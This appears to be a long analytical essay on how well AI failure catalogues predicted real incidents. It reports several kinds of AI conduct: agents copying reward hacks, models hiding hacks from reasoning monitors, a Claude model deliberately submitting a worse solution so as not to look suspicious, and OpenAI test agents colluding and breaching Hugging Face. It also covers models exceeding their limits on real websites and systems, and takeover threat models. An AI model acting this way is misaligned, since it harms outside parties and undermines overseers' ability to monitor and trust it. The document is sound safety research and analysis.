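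Some agents worked alone. Others shared a record of what their teammates had submitted, with each piece of work labelled accepted or rejected. These are some of the results:

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, working alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, labelled accepted | 94% |
| A cheat whose acceptance an audit had reversed | 68% |
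| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

The rows come from different experiments, so small differences between them mean little, but the large ones are hard to attribute to differences in experimental setup. In several experiments, Vaid changed only the cheat's label, and agents copied the cheat far more often when the label was "accepted".

The AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. They had learned a method from the record that worked on the faulty test even when the reviewer rejected it. A company that keeps rejected work where other agents can read it may therefore spread the cheating it has caught.

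Vaid also traced the first cheat to a single sentence that only the teams had received, which told them that passing the tests they could see was enough for acceptance. When teams started with an empty record, 33% of their agents cheated in the first round, compared with 7% of agents working alone. Lone agents given the sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents without it cheated in 4 of 68. A hazard analysis could easily overlook a sentence like that, and a manager could delete it in a minute.

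Warnings from honest agents worked better than rejection, provided they came early. With one cheater and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning cut this number to 12, and a second cut it to two. But once the record had labelled the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated even after a warning.

A shared record can cause several agents to fail together. One accepted cheat can lead most of a team to cheat, so multiplying the agents' separate cheating rates would badly understate the risk of them cheating together.

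The 94% can't go straight into a fault tree, however. Suppose that one task in 100 has a faulty test, and that agents on one in ten of those tasks can see an accepted cheat. These figures are invented, but with the rates of 94% and 4% from the table they give:

0.01 × (0.1 × 0.94 + 0.9 × 0.04) = 0.13% of tasks

The laboratory supplied two of the four numbers. Somebody would have to get the other two from a company's real work.

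The results also depend on the model and the task. Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. In another study that Vaid cites, however, the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did. In networks of 256 agents, cheating had spread from a single planted cheater to 30% of agents three rounds after the first exposure. When the same networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, so nobody knows yet whether agents would pass on other kinds of misconduct as readily.

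### A penalty in the wrong place

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of misbehaviour. Google doesn't penalise what its models write in this reasoning. To illustrate why, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) cites a case in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning during training.

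The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage reproduced in Cheng (2026), *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Over the course of the run:

- words to do with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning;
- features of its solutions that go with reward hacking became 26% more frequent;
- the share of hacks that it carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

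Anyone who read only the model's reasoning would have concluded that it was cheating much less. If the number of hacks rose in proportion to the features in the solutions, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Of these, the hacks not mentioned in the reasoning rose from about 11 to about 46, while those mentioned fell only from about 89 to about 80.

In a comparable run where the scoring process no longer had access to the model's thoughts, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty was the cause. But this was one small run, unconnected to any production model, and Google analysed it after the fact rather than designing it as an experiment.

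Planned experiments support the same conclusion. In a 2025 experiment described by Vaid, Baker and colleagues added a monitor of the model's reasoning to its training reward. Under strong training pressure, the model kept cheating but stopped writing that it intended to. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Cloud (2026) also reports models that responded to penalties by learning to hack in undetected ways.

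Cloud also tested a remedy. When an imperfect monitor flags an attempt as a possible cheat, training changes only a set of extra parameters added for the purpose. The developer deletes these parameters after training, which removes much or all of the cheating. Since the monitor never affects the reward, the model gets no extra reward for evading it. The method worked in models with 135 million to 8 billion parameters and preserved their improvement on the real task. A related experiment, in which a model with 32 billion parameters learned from a stronger model's transcripts, gave a similar result.

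The penalty appears on a map of failures as a safeguard that keeps cheating from leading to harm. These experiments show that it can also damage another safeguard, the developer's ability to read the model's reasoning.

### Failures that researchers can measure, and failures they can't

Once researchers can measure a failure, both they and AI agents can work on it quickly. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked AI agents to reduce ten failures in small open models, one failure at a time. The failures included deception, reward hacking, power seeking and sycophancy, which is agreeing with users when they are wrong. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour, saw the scores and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

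The agents had three to five tests for each failure. For each test, the researchers calculated how much of the possible improvement a method had achieved:

*c* = (score after training − score before) ÷ (perfect score − score before)

A rise from 64% to 91%, for example, gives *c* = 27 ÷ 36 = 0.75. The overall score was the geometric mean of these values, (*c*₁ × *c*₂ × … × *c*ₙ)^(1/*n*). A method that achieved 90% of the possible improvement on two tests and none on a third would score zero, whereas an ordinary average would give it 60%. This made it harder for an agent to succeed by training a model for one test. When the researchers let agents optimise for a single test, the improvement didn't carry over to others.

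For all ten failures, the highest-ranked method also improved the score on a test the agents never saw. The selected methods kept their benefit in models up to 4.7 times as large. On the seven failures for which a group of 28 experienced researchers had proposed methods, the agents' best method beat the group's best proposal.

That last comparison favours the agents. The humans had up to eight hours to produce one idea and no chance to revise it, while an agent's result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this, and see the result as a reason to divide the work, with people choosing or building the tests, agents searching for methods, and people refining what the agents find.

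People therefore still have to define each failure precisely enough to test for it, which depends on a good failure map. Before any agent could reduce deception, somebody had to define it as a model stating, under pressure, something it knows to be false. Chen and colleagues contrast their ten failures with problems that lack such a test, such as getting a model to reveal what it knows when its supervisors can't check the answer.

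*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes a failure of this second kind. Suppose AI agents do most of the research on making the next generation of AI safe, and none of them is trying to cause harm. Much of this research requires judgements that are hard to supervise. The results could look convincing and still contain systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice, and a company would then confidently deploy a dangerous system. A researcher can plant an error and see whether reviewers catch it, but this only tests the reviewers on errors that somebody already knew how to make.

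Anthropic's alignment researchers similarly ask what could make anyone comfortable widely deploying a model that could do extreme harm but generally doesn't in laboratory tests. They treat the question as open. They also suggest looking for behaviour that is merely unusual, because developers may not know in advance what a dangerous failure looks like.

A model can have a property for months before anyone can measure it. According to Cheng, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, which matters to anyone who monitors the model by reading that reasoning. Nobody knew this when the model was released because the test for it didn't exist yet.

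Researchers may never be able to reproduce some of the catalogued failures in a laboratory. They can put 256 agents in a network, but they can't rerun an economy with and without automation to see whether people lose their influence. For the slow loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe, experiments can test individual steps, such as whether managers stop checking an AI system's decisions once it has been right for long enough, but the case for the other steps will have to rely on history and argument.

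### Does a planted flaw behave like a natural one?

Sceptics can object that model organisms show only that a model trained to misbehave will misbehave. A flaw that researchers train into a model in a few hours may be easy to find and remove, while one that develops over months of training may be hard to separate from the model's useful abilities. If so, a detector or remedy that works in the laboratory could fail on flaws that develop on their own.

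The experiments give this objection some support. The model organism that Højmark and colleagues trained to please users kept drifting back toward pleasing the grader, partly because the original model already leaned that way, so they were studying a mixture of the planted tendency and an older one. Vaid offers a more direct comparison, in which agents copied cheats written by other agents in 48 of 84 cases but copied cheats written by the experimenters in only 11 of 84. An experiment that used only the experimenters' cheats would have badly underestimated how easily cheating spreads, whereas critics usually worry that planted flaws exaggerate the danger.

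Anthropic's researchers see the same problem in tools that look for signs of misbehaviour inside a network. If developers have no real examples, they must train the tool on invented ones, and someone must then check that it also works on models' real behaviour.

But planting flaws has a great advantage because the researcher knows the right answer. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, used this to train AI auditors, models that question another model to find its flaws. They put hidden instructions for bad behaviour into some target models and left others clean, so they could count both missed flaws and false alarms. A false-alarm rate can't be calculated on targets whose flaws are unknown. A small auditor trained this way matched a much stronger model, and its skill carried over to targets whose flaws came from training instead of instructions.

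Planting a cheat also helps researchers distinguish cause from coincidence. When cheating arises by itself in a team, the problem may just tempt every agent. Vaid could rule that out by choosing which agents see a cheat.

Several of these flaws have also arisen without anyone planting them, which is the best reply to the sceptics. The o3 snapshots came from a real training run, and nobody had trained them to prefer the grader. Højmark and colleagues list further cases from other developers' reports. Early snapshots of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would probably check. Claude Mythos obtained the answers to a task without authorisation, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

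Even safety researchers run into the problem by accident. Under Rosu and Wang's first two reward schemes, their auditors learned to manufacture alarming findings or to report conclusions they hadn't established. Chen and colleagues caught their automated researchers cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, for example by secretly using test data or resubmitting the same method to get a higher score by chance.

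These cases show that reward hacking and grader-pleasing can occur naturally. Researchers have seen some other flaws only after planting them, so we don't yet know whether those can occur naturally too. The cases also don't show that a remedy tested on a planted flaw will remove the natural version. A sensible map of failures would record whether the evidence for each one comes from natural or planted flaws.

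The size of an effect can also vary widely between models. Højmark and colleagues tested two open models that Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had trained to reward-hack. In one comparison, the average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model. A frequency measured in one model is therefore a poor guide to the frequency in another, and far more capable systems add further uncertainty. Remedies have a somewhat better record. Chen and colleagues had an AI agent train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 on only about 2,400 examples, and the resulting model came close to the released model's scores on the same ten failures.

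### Predicting which traits training will favour

Researchers would depend less on planted or natural examples if they could predict which flaws a given kind of training will produce. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), which Teun van der Weij and colleagues wrote with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a mathematical framework for making such predictions. The framework splits the change in how common a trait is during reinforcement learning into the separate pressures that cause it. One prediction is that making training more varied without using more computing power favours strategies that work everywhere, such as seeking reward.

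A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose a model can earn its reward on each kind of task either through a habit that works only on that kind of task or by working out what the grader wants, which works on every kind. At the start, this general strategy is a thousand times rarer than any of the habits. Training lasts 100 rounds, and each round makes the strategies it rewards 10% more common.

| Kinds of task | Rounds that reward each habit | Rounds that reward the general strategy | General strategy compared with a habit at the end |
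|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 1 to 1,000 |
| 2 | 50 | 100 | about 1 to 9 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | about 5 to 1 |

The general strategy gains the same amount in every row, but it wins in the last one because each habit gets less practice there. *Physics of RL*, an earlier and more careful toy model, leads to a similar hypothesis. In that model, a strategy that is rarer at the start can still dominate if training is varied enough. Each tenfold drop in the strategy's starting frequency multiplies the variety needed by about the same factor.

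If this is right, it's a problem for developers, who usually add variety to training to stop a model from learning narrow tricks. They could then use a map to spot the risk in a training plan before carrying it out. The rise in grader-pleasing during the o3 run fits the general idea that reinforcement learning favours such strategies, but it doesn't test the claim about variety, because Højmark and colleagues compared earlier and later points in a single run. Testing that claim would require training copies of the same model with equal computing power on narrower and wider sets of tasks, then measuring which copies side with the grader.

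## Have the maps predicted the failures that occurred?

Researchers can test a claim about training whenever they have the computing power, but to test a claim about how AI will fail outside the laboratory, they have to wait for events. Several such events happened in 2026. It is easy to misjudge old warnings against them, because a long list of warnings will probably include some that come true by chance. If each of the 1,725 risks in the MIT repository had a 2% chance of happening in some form in a given year (an invented figure), about 35 would happen, and anyone could then present those as successful predictions.

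### A fair test

A warning deserves credit for the outcomes it rules out. "AI will cause a security breach" rules out almost nothing. A warning that agents will attack an outside company by the end of 2026 to cheat on a test they can't pass gives a mechanism, a condition and a date, any of which could be wrong. Forecasters must also settle the wording before the event, because readers tend to interpret vague old sentences generously afterwards.

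Warnings on the same list that didn't come true have to count as well. One way to do this is to compare the map with a well-informed outsider who hasn't seen it:

credit if the failure happens = map's probability ÷ outsider's probability

credit if it doesn't = (1 − map's probability) ÷ (1 − outsider's probability)

Suppose a map gave a 10% chance to a failure that the outsider put at 1%, and it happened. The map's credit for that failure is 10% ÷ 1% = 10. Suppose the map also gave 28% to each of ten other failures that the outsider put at 10%, and none of them happened. Each failure that didn't happen multiplies the credit by 0.72 ÷ 0.90 = 0.8. If the failures are independent, the total credit is 10 × 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 1.07, so the map did hardly better than the outsider overall.

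The catalogues rarely attach probabilities to their entries, so nobody can calculate how accurately they predicted failures. People can only judge how closely each warning matched what happened in mechanism, conditions and timing.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It used ExploitGym, a set of exercises in which an agent receives software with a particular flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve hidden data called a flag. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. The agents were supposed to work alone and without the internet, but many contacted one another and went online, then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

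Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI with two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reconstructing what the agents had done. They found that about 1,200 agents had used a shared message board, sending over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

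Exercises that may have had no solution were a major cause of the attack. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 exercises (22%), yet these made up 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on the board. The agents could soon work out any flag without using the intended flaw. But they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. They spent days trying to fool this check, and the attack was mostly part of that effort. OpenAI's scorer didn't include the check, so the agents could have received full marks without attacking anyone.

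OpenAI attributes the behaviour to four kinds of misalignment: reward hacking, persistence on seemingly impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting goals from one another. No human directed the attack, and many agents recognised that it was outside their task. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part. In about 1,300 transcripts, Greenblatt and the METR investigators found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

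OpenAI had several chances to notice earlier:

| Date in 2026 | Warning sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board, and cases of forbidden internet access. | The leaders who handled the July alert did not grasp what the messages meant. |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run. | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. |
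| 4–5 July | Heavy activity by agents brought down an internal service. | OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed the tests on 7 July. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that an AI system had broken in. | OpenAI asked the next day, as a customer, whether its own data was affected. |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual use of credentials. | OpenAI stopped the tests, and on 20 July linked them to the break-in. |

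Hugging Face itself found the intrusion, largely with its own AI tools, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). OpenAI already had monitors that read models' reasoning, but it wasn't running them on these tests. It says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate makes the monitors look better than they are, because OpenAI had improved them with this incident in mind.

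The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took credentials and limited internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also gained administrator access to a research cluster at OpenAI. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models or datasets, and OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data or its products. The damage was minor compared with the catastrophes in the catalogues, though OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and Amodei has used it to argue for slowing AI development.

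The investigators' findings are firmer on the number of agents than on the agents' motives. Most transcripts were far too long for people to read in six days, so the investigators relied on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved. The investigators say they can't rule out that the model misled them. About 7% of the transcripts also contained commands that agents had faked, apparently as small tests of a way to deceive the scorer.

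### How close the earlier warnings came

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues, described how an agent might tamper with whatever calculates its reward. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), by Lewis Hammond and colleagues, sorted failures among groups of agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. NIST, the US standards agency, described research in which some leading models usually cheated when given impossible versions of common tests, and more capable models generally cheated more. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, included a misaligned group of AI agents inside a leading company.

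| Text | Mechanism | Conditions | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Concrete Problems* | Close: agents interfere with their own scoring. | Loose: more complex agents and surroundings. | None |
| *Multi-Agent Risks* | Partly right: agents collude, and a group can do what its members can't. | Mostly wrong: the main concern is agents already at work in the world. | Soon, without a date |
| NIST | Close for the cheating. | Close: capable models and impossible tasks. | Already happening in tests |
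| *AI 2027* | Partly right: copies of a model work together against their developer's wishes, but for long-term aims. | Close: inside the company, before public release. | September 2027, over a year too late |

*Concrete Problems* deserves the most credit for the reward hacking, because it predicted that the problem would become more common when most examples still came from games and simulations. By June 2026, laboratories had produced reward hacking many times, so an informed outsider would have expected more of it. NIST's warning was more specific but also easier to make. Hamin and Edelman, writing for the same agency, had also warned that agents could use their tools to cheat on evaluations.

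Hazard analysis came closest to predicting how people would respond. Mylius's 2025 scenario, in which staff put off a shutdown because of urgent work, resembles the decision on 27 June to let the test continue. OpenAI hasn't said whether the value of the test influenced its staff, so they may have had a different motive.

The earlier maps missed the agents' willingness to sacrifice their own results. Accounts of collusion usually assume that each agent gains from cooperating. On the message board, agents volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own exercises, so that others could learn from them. One agent that still had a very large budget worried about ending its run early, but agreed after others urged it to. OpenAI believes that the unauthorised communication began because it trains some agents to work in teams and the habit spread to agents that were meant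 to work alone. A map could have included this causal chain, starting with "train agents to cooperate". Vaid's experiments on cheating that spreads between agents support part of the chain, but Vaid published them after the attack, so they don't count as a prediction.

Most maps, including Yampolskiy's and the MIT repository, also placed the danger mainly after deployment. In this case, the impossible exercises, weakened safeguards and thousands of simultaneous agents were all part of the test. When OpenAI later reran the exercises with the instructions and software that ChatGPT customers get, the model's tendency to attack infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100.

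Deceiving people, the behaviour many researchers fear most, was largely absent. Anthropic's alignment researchers had listed altering records among the failures they had seen in agents, and at least 20% of the agents in the transcripts wanted to tamper with their own records, but to deceive an automatic scorer rather than people. The investigators found only rare and weak signs of agents trying to hide from humans, and warn that their searches could have missed stronger ones.

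Even an expert who had read OpenAI's first statement about the attack guessed many of its features wrongly. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, lists five mistaken expectations in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026). After reading the statement, Cotra assumed that a few agents had broken out separately, had perhaps seen one another's files by chance, and wanted to steal the answers. Cotra also hadn't expected the sacrifices or the tampering with records. It is unsurprising, then, that general warnings written years earlier missed these details.

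### Claude on real websites

The failures described in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) were much less severe. Claude models used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get past the limits of a browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the effects it has found were minimal.

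One form belonged to the Philadelphia police. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July Claude Haiku 4.5 had the job of inventing example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carrying them out. On a page about an unsolved homicide, it submitted a tip claiming to have seen someone "matching the description", although the page contained no description. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms. The police system flagged the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that Anthropic notified the police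 on 7 October, 81 days after the tip.

*Concrete Problems* fits this case well. It warned that an agent given one goal will be indifferent to everything the goal leaves out, like a robot that knocks over a vase because it is in the way. It also warned that developers probably can't list and penalise every kind of damage, and Anthropic's list of forbidden actions had this weakness. This was an easy prediction, though, because most informed people would have expected an agent that invented tasks on random web pages to do something inappropriate sooner or later.

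Anthropic had found more serious failures earlier in the year. In four incidents, Claude models broke into real systems during hacking exercises. The models had been told they were offline, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic attributes the break-ins to reckless behaviour and biased reasoning. It had reported milder forms of both before, so it had mapped these failure modes but underestimated how severe they could be. Its tests before release missed the problem because none used a hacking exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within its limits. Each run involved a single agent, and Anthropic found no attempt to coordinate with others.

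One of these incidents also exposed a problem with a recommended barrier. *Concrete Problems* suggested that agents do more of their exploring in simulations, where mistakes are harmless. Claude Mythos 5 kept reasoning that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence that it wasn't, and uploaded malicious software to a public repository, where fifteen real systems installed it. Anthropic later tried out a monitor that reads models' reasoning, but the monitor missed the danger because it also accepted Claude's reasoning that the environment was simulated.

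### A prominent warning that hasn't come true

In July 2023 Amodei told a US Senate subcommittee that within two to three years AI might be able to fill in the missing steps for making biological weapons, which would allow many more people to carry out large-scale attacks. The three years ended in July 2026, and nobody has publicly reported such an attack.

The absence of an attack doesn't settle whether the warning was wrong. Amodei forecast what AI would be able to do, not that anyone would use it in an attack, and he said the danger depended on whether developers put suitable safeguards in place. Several have since added protections against this kind of misuse. There may have been no attack because those protections work, because AI still can't supply some of the missing steps, or because few people want to carry one out.

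Still, critics have a fair complaint if a forecaster can explain every outcome. The forecast would have been easier to judge if it had given a date by which novices would pass a test of the ability, such as completing a specified set of harmless laboratory steps with a model's help.

### Incident databases and what they leave out

The AI Incident Database collects reports of harm involving AI, mostly from the news. Stanford University's AI Index, an annual survey of the field, counts 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025. Researchers can use such databases to find failures that nobody predicted and to compare many examples of the same kind of failure.

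The totals are a poor measure of how dangerous AI is becoming. If people used AI twice as much in 2025 as in 2024, the number of incidents per use fell by 22%. The true number of incidents may not have changed either, if reporters found 10% of them in 2024 and 15.5% in 2025.

Errors in individual entries can also mislead. The OECD's incident monitor uses AI-generated summaries. *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026) lists ChatGPT as the attacker, but most of the agents ran on an unreleased research model. Anyone using the database to study whether unreleased models cause harm would misclassify this case. *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), dated 1 September, places Anthropic's breaches between April and July. About a week later, Anthropic disclosed another from January.

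Databases also depend heavily on who has looked for incidents. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed about 141,000 test runs only after OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack. It found three incidents involving six runs, or about one run in 23,500. The review missed some runs with internet access, including the one in January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

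A database built from news reports would list the four incidents but not the millions of uneventful transcripts. It would also make a company that searches its records and publishes the results look worse than one that does neither. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* says METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log such cases systematically and have the most serious ones investigated in depth.

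### Keeping score from now on

A standing record would pair each prediction with what later happened. Cotra's essay contains a good candidate for it, a forecast that AI agents will likely be able to set up a "rogue deployment" within six months, meaning a hidden and lasting operation of their own inside an AI company. The forecast was still open in early December 2026. It is more specific than most, but somebody would have to add several details before anyone could score it:

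| What the record needs | What Cotra supplies | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| The failure | Agents can keep a covert operation running inside an AI company. | How long it must last, and what it must hide from |
| The mechanism | Agents cooperate on a larger scale, with more ambitious aims and more deception. | Which of these are essential |
| The deadline | Six months from the end of August 2026 | An exact date |
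| The probability | "Likely" | A number |
| The deciding evidence | None | A safe test of the ability that people agree on in advance |
| The barriers | A general concern that agents could compromise monitoring | Which safeguards the company is assumed to have |

Cotra also says the Hugging Face attack "feels like" more than halfway to a full AI takeover. No event could show this was right or wrong by a particular date, so it doesn't belong in the record.

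Someone other than the forecaster, with access to companies' internal logs, would have to judge the outcomes. News reports would be especially inadequate for Cotra's forecast, because if agents set up an operation and kept it hidden, the forecast would appear to have failed. The judge would also need to know about near misses, such as the alert of 27 June, and how many similar runs had passed without trouble.

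The record should allow corrections to outcomes but never to predictions. In July, Anthropic said that its models had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were part of a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased toward that belief, and said it shouldn't have relied so much on what they claimed to believe. A score based on the July account would have counted the incidents as simple operational failures.

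Some predictions would be dangerous to publish in full, because a precise account of how agents could defeat a safeguard might help an attacker. Forecasters could deposit a sealed copy with an independent body and publish only the date, the probability and the general type of failure. The body would open the copy after the deadline and release whatever was safe. It would also have to keep the predictions that turned out wrong, since forecasters and companies have little reason to publicise those.

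## How much can a map miss?

A scoring record covers only the failures that somebody predicted. A map can leave out a failure because nobody thought of it, because it arises only when several listed failures combine, because only a more capable system would produce it, or because the model doesn't show it during testing. These gaps need different remedies, so a company that has dealt with one may not have addressed the others.

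### Failures nobody thought of

An engineer can list the ways a valve might fail because a valve does only a few things. A general-purpose AI system can do many, and Jackson and colleagues warn that this leads to new failure modes that are hard to list in advance. According to Ziosi and colleagues, most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. More effort would help only up to a point. Ajeya Cotra had read OpenAI's first statement about the Hugging Face attack and still didn't expect agents to sacrifice their own results.

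A barrier can stop a failure that nobody has imagined, though. Without a route to the internet, the agents couldn't have attacked Hugging Face for any reason. A company can therefore list the few things almost any dangerous AI would need, such as network access, passwords and computing power, and guard them. Someone still has to argue that the list is complete and that the guards work, and that argument could be wrong.

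Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain how to allow for this. If a safety report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a million, that is the chance if the report's argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the argument's being sound. The full probability is then:

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

The vertical bar means "given that". Suppose there is a 1% chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1% chance of catastrophe if it is:

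P(X) = 0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0001

The total is about one in ten thousand, a hundred times the calculated risk. Nearly all of it comes from the second term. If the physicists or engineers refined their calculation until it gave a risk of one in a billion, the total would drop by only about 1%.

Retraction rates offer a rough check on whether a 1% chance of a serious flaw is reasonable. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal got as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted. The flaw may lie in the calculation, the model or the underlying theory. Castle Bravo's designers understood the theory but left a reaction out of their model. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old was wrong because of a flaw in the theory, since nobody yet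 knew about radioactive heating.

Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider began work in the United States, physicists calculated that it had less than a two-in-a-billion chance per year of making a kind of matter that could consume the Earth. Their argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 0.3%, over a million times the risk they calculated. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom did find a flaw, but only after the collider had been running for five years. The argument treated the survival of planets and stars as evidence of safety, but observers will always find that their own planet has survived, however rare that is. The corrected estimate of the risk was even lower than the original.

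There are some natural objections to this way of reasoning:

- An unknown mistake could just as easily mean that the true risk is lower. That is so for a risk of 50%, but below one in a million there is very little room, and above it there is a lot.
- Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world, so the formula seems to forbid everything. Ord and colleagues reply that without any plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil is just as likely to end the world, and the two cancel out.
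- The formula applies to its own authors, who may have made a mistake. They agree. But if they have even a 10% chance of being right, a calculated risk of one in a billion that they would raise to one in a million should still rise to about one in ten million.

A second argument that doesn't depend on the first helps a great deal. If each has a 1% chance of being flawed and the flaws are independent, both fail in only one case in 10,000, and the total in the example above falls to about two in a million. Physicists did something like this for the Large Hadron Collider. They argued first that any tiny black holes would evaporate. If that was wrong, they argued, the black holes would carry an electric charge that made them harmless or else would show up in nature. Their third argument was that, if both of the others failed, the black holes would either grow too slowly to matter or already have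 destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

AI developers have a harder time finding independent arguments, since one deceptive model could defeat several of them at once. The formula also matters less for large estimates. A 1% chance of a mistake hardly changes a risk estimate of 10%, but it can undermine a claim that the risk is tiny. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, rests its assessment partly on the claim that "Threat modeling is sufficient", and the chance that this claim is false belongs in the formula's second term.

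### Failures that arise in combination

Even a map that correctly listed every individual failure could miss combinations of them. The 1,725 risks in the MIT repository form about 1.5 million pairs and 854 million groups of three, far more than anyone could examine.

Probability models grow in the same way. In a Bayesian network, a diagram of how events affect one another's probabilities, an event that depends on ten yes-or-no conditions needs a probability for each of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. Jackson and colleagues add that standard networks can't directly represent feedback loops. An analyst would therefore struggle to use one to model a case like Google's misplaced penalty, where the safeguard changed the behaviour it was supposed to catch.

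An incident at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, shows how ordinary the conditions for a failure can be. In July 2026, AISI was testing whether Claude Mythos 5 could hack into a simulated network and retrieve data. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, as it usually did, and that the model ran without its normal cyber safeguards. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. AISI says that no real-world harm resulted.

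In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) later reran the situation in simulation. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the test. Testers have good reasons to connect a model to the internet and to remove its safeguards, and a model that assumes it is in a simulation does little damage if it is in a sealed one. Together, these three conditions led to an attack on a stranger.

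Analysts can ignore most of the 1.5 million pairs. Failures usually interact through something they share, such as a network, a password, a message board or an overworked engineer, and a list of shared things is much shorter than a list of pairs. Removing one ingredient also blocks every combination that needs it, including those that nobody has listed. For example, AISI no longer gives models internet access by default in these tests. But agents can create new links for themselves, as they did at OpenAI, so the list of shared things may be out of date within hours.

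### Failures that appear only in more capable systems

The irreversibility argument assumed that studying weak systems can teach people about strong ones. Bensinger and colleagues doubt that it can teach them enough. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. While an AI is too weak to take over, people can survive its failures and learn from them.
2. The first AI that is able to take over differs from all the earlier ones in that respect, and probably in many others.
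3. Safety methods must therefore work the first time under conditions in which nobody has been able to try them.

Slower progress gives people more time to prepare but doesn't remove the third step. The problem is worst if an AI behaves well only because it would lose a fight. Like an employee who steals only when nobody could find out, such an AI would have a perfect record until its first real opportunity.

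The number of differences matters too. Suppose 20 things change between the last safe system and the first dangerous one, and researchers have a 90% chance of preparing properly for each. If each success is independent of the others, their chance of getting all 20 right is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. At 99% each, it is about 82%. These figures are invented, but a similar gap in estimates can lead people who agree on the structure of the argument to opposite conclusions about the danger.

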